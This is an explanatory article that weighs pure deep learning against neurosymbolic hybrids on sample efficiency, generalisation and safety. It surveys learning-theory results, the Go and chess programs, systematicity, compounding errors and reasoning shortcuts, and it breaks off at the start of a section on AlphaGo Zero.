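# Deep Learning Alone or Hybrid Neural and Symbolic Systems: The Evidence on Sample Efficiency, Robust Generalisation and Safety

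## What the two sides claim

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). It trains neural networks, which are large sets of simple equations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce errors or increase a reward. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. Engineers call a system end-to-end if one trained network turns raw input into the final output, with no hand-written stage in between.

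Symbolic AI is older than deep learning. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an overview of the field, associates the word "symbolic" with explicit symbol manipulation, in which a program applies exact rules to discrete items, such as numbers or logical statements, as a pupil does in column arithmetic. A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, joins a neural network to a symbolic part. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning alone can produce systems that learn from few examples and cope with new situations, or whether it needs symbolic parts.

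Hardly anyone still argues for rules alone. In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun explained that turning human expertise into rules is slow and expensive, and that the world is too ambiguous for anyone to finish the job. One long attempt, a project called Cyc, began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a 2025 Scientific American feature reprinted from Nature, gives the example "People love their children", which is not true of everyone.

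A self-driving car illustrates this division of labour. No programmer can write a rule that describes how every pedestrian looks in all clothing and lighting, so a neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from pictures. A programmer can write "stop at a red light" in one line of code. The car chooses a route by search, which means generating many possible options and comparing them. Chess programs choose moves in the same way.

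One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples or trials to reach the same level of performance. A person can learn to drive in a few months of lessons, so a network that needs millions of miles of recordings to drive equally well is far less sample-efficient.

Generalisation means doing well on cases outside the training data, but people use the word for three different demands. The mildest is handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when a self-driving car trained on the streets of one city drives down an ordinary street there that it hasn't seen before. Out-of-distribution generalisation is more demanding because the new cases differ systematically from the old ones, as when the same car drives in a country with snow, trams and traffic on the other side of the road. Worst-case robustness means performing acceptably even on inputs chosen to cause a failure,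 such as a stop sign with stickers placed on it to make the network misread it.

Writers on the subject often treat these tests as one, but a car can pass the mildest of them for years and still fail the other two. Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who contrasts people with Tesla's Autopilot. She says that people learn the rules of the road in one city and then drive in many others, while Autopilot can log billions of miles and still crash in unfamiliar scenes "or be fooled with a few strategically placed stickers". The unfamiliar scenes are an out-of-distribution problem, whereas the stickers are an attack, and fixing one problem need not fix the other.

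### Capability, data and safety

Advocates of hybrids tend to make three claims together. They say that hybrids can do things that deep learning alone cannot do, or cannot do reliably, and that hybrids need fewer examples. On safety, they say that people have better grounds to trust a hybrid, because someone can read its rules, check its outputs or prove that certain failures will not occur.

Adding a symbolic component to a neural network can easily support one of these three claims without supporting the others. A route planner lets a self-driving car reach any address on the map, but the car's camera network still needs as many pictures of pedestrians as before. A limiter that blocks any speed above the legal one makes the car safer in that respect but, if anything, less capable.

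In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), the computer scientist Vaishak Belle and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make all three claims. They list six weaknesses of purely neural models. Poor structured reasoning and failure under changed conditions concern capability. The need for large datasets concerns sample efficiency, and so, in part, does the difficulty of adding expert knowledge. Opacity and the lack of guarantees concern safety. There are no guarantees because a network outputs probabilities and can give some probability to an outcome that breaks a constraint.

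The other side answers these claims separately, some only briefly. Asked whether hybrids will help with the ethical problems of AI, Browning and LeCun reply "no" and give no argument. On data, they point out that newer networks train by predicting missing parts of their own input and so no longer depend on hand-labelled examples. This answers a complaint about labelling, but not Marcus's complaint about the quantity of data.

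### The case for building symbols in

Marcus has argued for hybrid systems since his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. His best-known attack on deep learning alone, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), set out ten challenges. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists these challenges, which include a need for large amounts of data, limited transfer to new problems, trouble with hierarchical structure, opacity, and an inability to tell causes from correlations.

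The list rests on an argument about variables. In the equation y = 3x + 2, x stands for any number, so the rule works as well for three million as for 3. A network that learns the same relation from examples between 1 and 10 is not guaranteed to follow it outside that range. The traffic rule "give way to whatever comes from the right" also contains a variable, so it covers a donkey cart as well as a van. Marcus also wants structured representation from the symbolic tradition, so that "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" reliably differ in meaning. He wants a database-like separation of individuals from kinds too, and blames its absence for the false statements that language models produce.

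This symbolic machinery does not learn anything, as Marcus concedes in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He therefore wants a hybrid that uses operations over variables for abstraction and deep learning for learning, rather than a return to rules.

How much should engineers build in? Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

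Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in formats of representation, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, a would be as small as possible, and everything else would come from e. In a debate at New York University in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten elements he thought AI would need, and by his account LeCun replied that none had to be innate.

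In their 2026 paper, Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary" for progress but "not sufficient on its own". They argue that it is needed because reliable answers about the world require a model of the world. They also admit that a network may violate a rule that engineers imposed during training. Their evidence against scaling (making networks and datasets ever larger) is weaker than the argument from variables. Much of it comes from studies between 2022 and 2025 in which language models failed particular tests, and such results go out of date fast.

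### The case for learning them

The most quoted text on the other side is a short blog essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). It describes the same sequence in the history of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses more computation overtakes theirs.

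"The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. Many readers take the essay as a defence of neural networks against everything else, but search is a textbook symbolic component. Sutton's chess example is the program that beat the world champion in 1997 by massive search, with learning playing little part. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that combines tree search with neural networks, is therefore close to what the essay recommends.

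Sutton's essay favours search and learning over hand-crafted knowledge. In the Scientific American feature, he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The feature misreports his account of chess when it says that early programs lost to ones "simply fed lots of game data". It also offers Stockfish, the leading chess program, as a sign that the essay underrates symbolic systems. But Stockfish combines a neural network with a search through legal moves, so it relies on the methods Sutton favours. A tree search that works from the rules of Go contains very little of what a Go master knows. Both Marcus's description of that search as symbolic and Sutton's description of it as general are accurate.

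Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, took a harder line. Marcus, an opponent of that view, collects Hinton's statements in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his 2022 reply to Browning and LeCun. In 2015 Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio ended an article in Nature by calling for rules over symbols to be replaced "by operations on large vectors", meaning arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Hinton later compared working on symbols to working on petrol engines when electric ones were plainly the future. In November 2020 he told Technology Review, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

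LeCun's view is different, and it has changed. Browning and LeCun accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they deny that engineers have to build in the ability. One reason is that training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, which requires smooth functions. A rule that flips from "stop" to "go" has no usable slope, so the error signal cannot pass back through it to the weights behind it. They also fear that a hand-made module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck and block solutions that no programmer would have thought of. Finally, they argue that critics have repeatedly said neural networks had reached a limit, and that the networks got past it each time.

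Marcus replied that past success does not guarantee success on the next problem, and that using symbols does not by itself rule out smooth training. He mainly disputed the terms, arguing that whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it acquired them, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He read the essay, with some justification, as a retreat from what LeCun had been saying for a decade. But if a network that learns its own symbols counts as a hybrid, then the success of Hinton's programme would count as a win for Marcus, and no result could count against him.

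By 2026 LeCun and Marcus agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both reject the idea that scaling alone will be enough. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun called finding answers by search "absolutely crucial" and said that a pure language model does no search. He wants the search to run over abstract, continuous representations that the system has learned, not over words or other discrete tokens. He and Marcus still disagree about how much to build into a system and whether the things it reasons with should be discrete.

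Bengio's case is similar. He and Marcus debated live on 23 December 2019, after a year of argument on Twitter. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a news item from that time, describes the debate as remarkably civil and reports that both men accepted that the camps should work together. Marcus recalls that Bengio explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation that evening, and then spent the following years working on deliberate, step-by-step reasoning in neural networks, which looks to Marcus like much the same goal.

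Some researchers are impatient with the dispute. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American, "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better." But she thinks one use of symbols, Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics, was almost surely a bad idea.

### Where the symbolic part sits

"Hybrid" covers designs with little in common. It helps to distinguish them by where the symbolic part is in the system. The working examples below come from Belle and Marcus and from Scientific American; the car is the imaginary one described above.

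| Place of the symbolic part | In the car | Working example |
|---|---|---|
| Only in training | A simulator penalises the network for crossing a solid line; the finished car contains no such rule | Semantic loss, which adds logical constraints to the training error |
| Around the network at run time | A route planner asks the network to rate each road | The tree search in AlphaGo |
| A tool the network calls | The network looks up a distance in a map database | ChatGPT with the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha |
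| A checker of outputs | A limiter blocks any command to exceed the speed limit | AlphaProof, a mathematics system whose proofs go through the proof checker Lean |
| Built into the network | "Red means stop" enters the network's own arithmetic as a statement with a degree of truth between 0 and 1 | Logic tensor networks |
| Learned inside the network | The network works out right of way from recordings of drivers | What Hinton and LeCun expect; no agreed example |

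A system can belong in several rows. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's geometry program, learned from proofs that a symbolic program generated and also runs a symbolic deduction engine when it solves problems.

The rows support different claims. A rule used only in training may reduce the number of examples needed, but it does not guarantee that the trained network will follow it, as Belle and Marcus's admission about disobeyed rules implies. A checker can reject a bad output however the network produced it, but it does not reduce the data the network needs. AlphaProof relies on a checker, so it is not evidence that hybrids learn from less data.

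People also disagree about which systems count as hybrids. Belle and Marcus note in a footnote that people dispute whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the way that a dedicated logic solver does, but they don't resolve the question. In his own article, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as neurosymbolic because conventional if-then code surrounds the language model. But he has also written that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. By that standard, almost every AI product on sale is a hybrid, so we learn very little from the claim that hybrids are winning.

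### Who won at Go

Whether AlphaGo counts as a hybrid depends on the definition. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a study of contests between AI and human players, describes the original program as a combination of Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that look best so far, and neural networks that learned from professional games and self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. DeepMind presented that version as a system that started *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and as proof of "a pure reinforcement learning approach", one that learns from reward alone.

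Marcus called the same family of programs "a deeply structured hybrid". The programmers had built in the whole tree search, along with the rules of Go, the layout of the board, and a procedure that exploits the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. Leaving that procedure out when a later version, AlphaZero, played chess also took human knowledge, because rotation matters in chess. He contrasted these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search and was much nearer to a blank slate.

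If a hybrid is any system that contains both a network and a symbolic algorithm, hybrids won at Go. If the contest was between human knowledge of Go and general methods with a lot of computation, Sutton's side won, and more clearly with AlphaGo Zero than with AlphaGo, because AlphaGo Zero didn't use human games. The rotation procedure counts slightly against Sutton, whose essay lists symmetries among the things people should stop building in. The victory over human champions doesn't show whether a network could have managed without the search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari system on Go, failed, and not disclosed it, but he offered no evidence. The way to find out is to remove the search and see how well the network plays.

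The two sides had the same dispute in 2019 over an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out the solution, while the network only moved the fingers. Others answered that with more training the network could have learned to work out the solution too. Both claims may well be true, since Marcus was describing the system OpenAI had built and the others were describing a hypothetical one.

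### What AI researchers think

Both sides often say that most researchers agree with them, and one large survey is cited as evidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Slightly over 55% of all respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own work.

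In the report's paraphrase of the key question, respondents estimated "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more (including 24.8% who said 75% or more), and the other 38.2% said 25% or less. No answers fell between 25% and 50%, so the form probably offered fixed steps. If the percentages refer to the people who took the reasoning questions, the 61.8% is about 160 people, a third of the full sample.

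It is hard to know what they meant by "half", since a part of a system can be small in code but important to its performance. In AlphaGo, the search is a small part of the code but, by Marcus's account, vital to the play. Only 23.7% of the same group thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, which seems inconsistent with a majority for half-symbolic machines. Their support for integrating learning and reasoning is clearer, with 76.9% rating it as very important.

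The survey's better-known result comes from a different question. Asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas. That question did not mention symbols, so a researcher who wants a new kind of neural network and no hand-built rules, as LeCun does, could have answered "very unlikely".

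Press accounts have blurred AAAI's questions about scaling and symbolic techniques. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the scaling question to large language models. Scientific American reported that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, and that the vast majority said no. But the symbolic question was about reasoning, and it asked for a percentage. Because AAAI groups answers from zero to 25% together, the published figures do not show how many respondents thought neural networks could manage human-level reasoning without any symbolic techniques.

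## What theory says about learning and generalisation

Part of the dispute over hybrids is mathematical. One of the oldest relevant results, the universal approximation theorem, concerns what neural networks can represent. It shows that a network with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of simple units between input and output, can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired if it has enough units. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it does not show how to find them, and it puts no limit on the number of examples the learner will need. It therefore does not settle the dispute, although enthusiasts sometimes quote it as if it did.

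A stairwell lamp with a switch on every floor can be wired to be on whenever an odd number of switches are up, so that flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. Mathematicians call this rule parity, and a programmer can write it in one line. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that a neural network can also represent parity for d switches with slightly more than 3d/2 hidden units, or about 150 units for 100 switches.

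Finding the right weights for those units is much harder. Networks learn through small corrections to their weights, a method called gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a slightly noisy version of this method fails on every parity rule above a certain size, at least for networks with one hidden layer. Roughly, a parity rule with even one switch missing is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, so the method has no slope to follow.

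Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, distinguish two causes of failure. The learner may be unable to express a good rule, or it may be able to express one but fail to find it. Parity is an example of the second, and not an isolated one. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), any family of models rich enough to express formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. This is a worst-case result, so most targets in the same family may still be easy to learn.

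### No learning without assumptions

Now suppose that the lamp has ten switches and nobody knows the wiring. The switches have 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings. A learner sees whether the lamp is on or off for 500 of them and has to predict the other 524. If any wiring is possible, the learner can infer nothing about the rest from the 500 examples. For every wiring that fits the examples and makes a particular guess right, another fits them equally well and makes the guess wrong. Averaged over all wirings, the learner's predictions for unseen settings are right half the time, whatever method it uses.

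According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner succeeds on every task. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a version in which the learner sees fewer than half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a perfectly predictable rule on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting at least an eighth of cases wrong. Another learner that favoured that rule from the start would learn it easily.

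The no free lunch theorem implies that any system that learns must have an inductive bias, which is a set of assumptions that make it prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. Marcus is therefore right that something has to be innate. But the theorem doesn't require these assumptions to take the form of symbols, and a mild preference for simple patterns would be enough. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends neural networks by arguing that real problems share a great deal of structure, rather than being a random draw from all possible rules, and that the biases of neural networks happen to suit that structure.

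### How many examples a learner needs

A standard result in learning theory puts a number on the value of assumptions. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, give it as follows:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

H is the set of rules the learner will consider, and |H| is its size. The highest error rate we will tolerate is ε, and δ is the risk we accept of getting a rule with a higher one. If m is at least this large and the learner finds a rule in H that fits m random examples perfectly, then that rule's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

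The proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound to at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

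If ε and δ are both 0.05 in the ten-switch example, 1/ε is 20 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. One modest assumption is that the wiring follows an "AND" rule, such as "the lamp is on if switch 2 is up and switch 7 is down". In such a rule, each switch must be up, must be down or doesn't matter, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules.

| What the learner will consider | Number of rules | ln of that number | Examples needed |
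|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rules (an odd number of some chosen switches are up) | 2^10 | 6.9 | about 200 |
| AND rules | 3^10 | 11.0 | about 280 |
| Every possible wiring | 2^1024 | 709.8 | about 14,000 |

With no assumption about the wiring, the formula gives a requirement of about 14,000 examples, although only 1,024 different settings exist. Gomes's lecture slides, *Computational Learning Theory*, note that a learner with no such assumption does no better than a lookup table. The gap widens quickly as switches are added. With 20 switches, learning an AND rule takes about 500 examples, while learning unrestricted wiring takes about 14.5 million.

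Parity needs the fewest examples of any rule in the table, but gradient descent fails to learn it once there are enough switches. Training can therefore fail for reasons other than a shortage of data. A method that solves equations instead of following gradients can learn parity easily.

Wrong assumptions can cause errors that more data will not fix. Suppose the lamp depends on two switches, like the light in a corridor with a switch at each end, and is on when exactly one of them is up. No AND rule describes this. The best available is "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down", which misses the other way of turning on the lamp and is wrong for a quarter of all settings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the part of the error that comes from the choice of H approximation error, and the part that shrinks with more data estimation error. Approximation error would explain why, in Sutton's history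 of AI, built-in knowledge helps at first and progress then levels off.

### Why large networks generalise anyway

The formula greatly overestimates how many examples a modern network needs. A network with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^(800 million) different forms. At the same ε and δ, the formula requires about 11 billion examples, yet engineers have trained networks of roughly this size to classify images well with little more than a million pictures. Other classical bounds often predict error rates above 100% for deep networks, as *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes.

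The formula isn't false. It gives a number of examples that is always enough, and for a large network that number is far more than necessary, because the formula treats every setting of the weights as equally likely to come out of training. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theory already had the remedy, which is to weight the rules instead of counting them. For error rates, the bound becomes:

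true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of examples and P is the weight given to the learned rule before seeing any data. If all rules get the same weight, ln(1/P) equals ln|H|. If simple rules get more weight and the network learns a simple one, the bound can be small even though the network could have expressed much more complex rules. In practice, one can measure simplicity by compressing the trained network and checking the file size.

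Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with many terms and larger penalties on higher powers of x. Given points on a straight line, it fits the straight line, but it can still fit a curve if the data follow one. A designer can therefore encourage a structure without imposing it. Convolutional networks are designed so that moving an object in a picture moves the network's response in the same way. Wilson cites evidence that vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can respect this symmetry more closely after training than convolutional networks do.

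*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the informative bounds for language models mostly cover compressed copies, such as a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with only 2 bits per weight, and may not hold for the original models.

A bigger limitation is that all of these bounds assume test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they guarantee nothing about out-of-distribution cases or deliberate attacks. Those are the cases that most worry advocates of hybrids.

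### Fixed depth and written steps

Other theorems concern the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the number of steps the network can perform in sequence depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the problem.

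Suppose five cups in a row are shuffled a thousand times, and the task is to give their final order. The obvious method is to update the order after every shuffle, which takes a thousand steps in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reports that, if some widely believed conjectures about computation hold, no transformer that has to answer without first writing out intermediate steps can solve this kind of problem at every length, even with ideal weights. Under the same conjectures, such a transformer also cannot always tell whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

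Transformers can get around this limit with chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and reads them back as it goes. It can then write down the order of the cups after each shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the benefit depends on the length of the chain. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, including one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

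Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks, including composing permutations. On the three tasks that seem to require sequential steps, shallow models succeeded with a chain of thought, while models without one needed many layers or failed.

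The proofs concern idealised transformers with hand-chosen weights, so they show what a transformer can represent, but not whether training would find those weights. Li and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that it can, though with a large supply of synthetic data. The theorems also establish a need for sequential steps, which a hybrid can get from an outside program and a transformer can get by writing out its intermediate work. The claim that fixed depth prevents transformers from doing multi-step reasoning therefore applies only when they cannot write out these steps.

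### Which rules extend to longer inputs

In his argument about variables, Marcus said that a network may learn a rule on small cases and fail to follow it on larger ones. Theorists can now say a good deal about when this happens in transformers. Their main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0.

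A proof from 2025 guarantees that transformers extend any rule expressible in C-RASP to longer inputs, and experiments suggest that they tend to fail on other rules. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) determined exactly which of the rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check are expressible in C-RASP, and gave a procedure for deciding any given case. Neither parity nor the shuffling of cups qualifies. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, and their theory predicted success and failure better than earlier theories. In one task, valid strings consist of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and in another they consist of the blocks "ab" and "aabb". The tasks look almost identical, but transformers extend one far better than the other.

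The guarantee applies only to an idealised learner that trains on longer and longer inputs and eventually settles on one algorithm, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains. It also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gave sufficient lengths for one-layer programs and some two-layer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) then proved that, even for two-layer programs, no general algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the rule. The proof shows that C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

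For transformers whose arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, as on real hardware, the same team did find a limit on how long the training strings need to be. This limit grows exponentially with the size of the rule, and in the worst case training requires a string that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that in practice transformers often extend a rule to longer strings fairly quickly, and it reduces the limit from exponential to polynomial by writing long repetitive strings in shortened form.

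So Marcus's worry is correct for only some rules. A programmer can write a parity program that works on inputs of any length. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps probably won't learn to compute parity at every length, but it can learn to balance brackets.

### Systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a much older argument for symbols in 1988. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A symbolic system accounts for it easily because it represents the first sentence as a relation with three slots, I(a, b, c), and can reorder the same names to form the second, I(b, c, a). A neural network might represent each sentence as a separate pattern, with no part that stands for Ann, in which case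 nothing in its design explains why the two abilities go together.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. If networks lack internal parts and rules for combining them, they will fail to behave as people do. If they have such parts and rules, they are merely one way of building a symbolic system, just as a silicon chip is another, and the symbolic theory of the mind stands.

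The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity in neural networks needed explaining, and he tried to explain it. His networks represent each word and each role as a list of numbers, and combine a word with its role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" is then the sum of Ann-as-introducer, Bill-as-introduced and Claire-as-recipient, and other sentences reuse the same word lists in different roles. He conceded that this takes ingenuity, whereas a symbolic system is systematic with almost no extra work. Even a symbolic system isn't automatically systematic, because a programmer could write a grammar in which Ann can only be the introducer.

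Another reply is that networks can learn to be systematic. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in Nature in 2023 that they had met the challenge by training a transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that model on 100 random phrases, trying each phrase with every pairing of words and colours. The model got 51 phrases right under every pairing and 25 wrong under every pairing. Its training had covered operations with outputs of two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When they trained a new version without operations of length four, it could not reliably carry out operations of that length, although its training had included lengths three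 and five.

These results are evidence against one small model with a fixed vocabulary, and they may not apply to large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on the new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

Their deeper objection is that even good behaviour would not be enough without an explanation. A list of four memorised sentences can be complete without explaining why every mind that knows one of them knows all four. It is fair to expect that explanation from a theory of the human mind, but an engineer who wants a reliable system does not need it if the system keeps behaving well. The dilemma also has the same flaw as Marcus's "learned hybrid", because no experiment with networks could refute it.

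### Do errors compound?

A popular argument against language models is that small errors compound over long tasks. If each step is right with probability 99%, then 100 steps are all right with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, and a thousand steps would almost never all be right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula, (1 − ε)^N, for the probability that N steps with error rate ε succeed. It states that the formula requires errors to be independent and the final answer to be right only if every step is right.

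A system that can notice and repair its mistakes does not need to get every step right the first time. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, so that 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the system fixes them, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the success rate rises to 90%. A check that catches only half the errors still raises the success rate to 61%. Some proofs of decay rule out repair from the start. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures output quality in a way that means later tokens can never make up for an early error.

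A proof checker is an ideal detector of bad steps in formal mathematics. A programming agent can also find errors by running tests, and a model can reread its own work, although it may overlook the same mistake twice. Repair also requires that the mistake can be undone, which is possible for a bad edit to a file but not for a car collision.

The assumption that errors at each step are independent also fails, and models sometimes do worse than it predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents. One model completed 76% of short tasks and, if its errors were independent, would have completed 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The three strongest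 models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating every token as equally risky. They cite measurements in which only 5 to 10% of tokens depended on distant context. They add that mistakes on the important tokens tend to differ between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts removes many of those mistakes.

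*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, even taking the formula at face value, an improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test can let a system complete much longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

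Hybrids have a theoretical weakness of their own. In a common design, a neural network converts raw input into symbols, and a symbolic part applies rules to them. This design is attractive because the rules can replace some of the training labels. For example, if the symbolic part can add, engineers can train the network on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums.

Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed what can go wrong, which they call a reasoning shortcut. The system gives correct answers and obeys its rules, but the network has attached the wrong meanings to what it sees. A benchmark called MNIST-Half, which *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses, shows how easily this happens. The training data contain only four sums:

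0 + 0 = 0  
0 + 1 = 1  
2 + 3 = 5  
2 + 4 = 6

The first two lines fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but the other two give only two equations for three unknowns, the meanings of 2, 3 and 4. Training therefore does not favour the right solution. A network that reads every handwritten 2 as "three", every 3 as "two" and every 4 as "three" gets 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, so its training score is perfect. Given a 3 and a 4, it answers 5 instead of 7. In related experiments with too few sums, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) reports that several training methods very often learned a wrong solution.

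*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses a similar failure in a driving system with the rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time. But if engineers move the network into an ambulance and add a rule that lets it pass red lights, the ambulance may drive at a pedestrian. The rules are all readable, but inspecting them alone would not reveal the fault because they are all correct.

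Better data can remove the ambiguity. Adding the single example 2 + 2 = 4 to the four sums would settle the meaning of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4. According to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), the digit task is provably free of reasoning shortcuts when the training set includes every pair of digits. Engineers can't collect every combination of things that a car might meet, so they would have to label at least some pedestrians and red lights directly, and each added label reduces the saving in labels that the rules were supposed to bring.

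## Go and chess programs with the search taken out

Engineers can switch off the tree search in a program of the AlphaGo family and let the neural network choose moves alone. The drop in strength measures how much the search, the symbolic part of the program, contributes during a game. It does not measure how much search contributed during training, and nearly all the programs below also used search to train the network.

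### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

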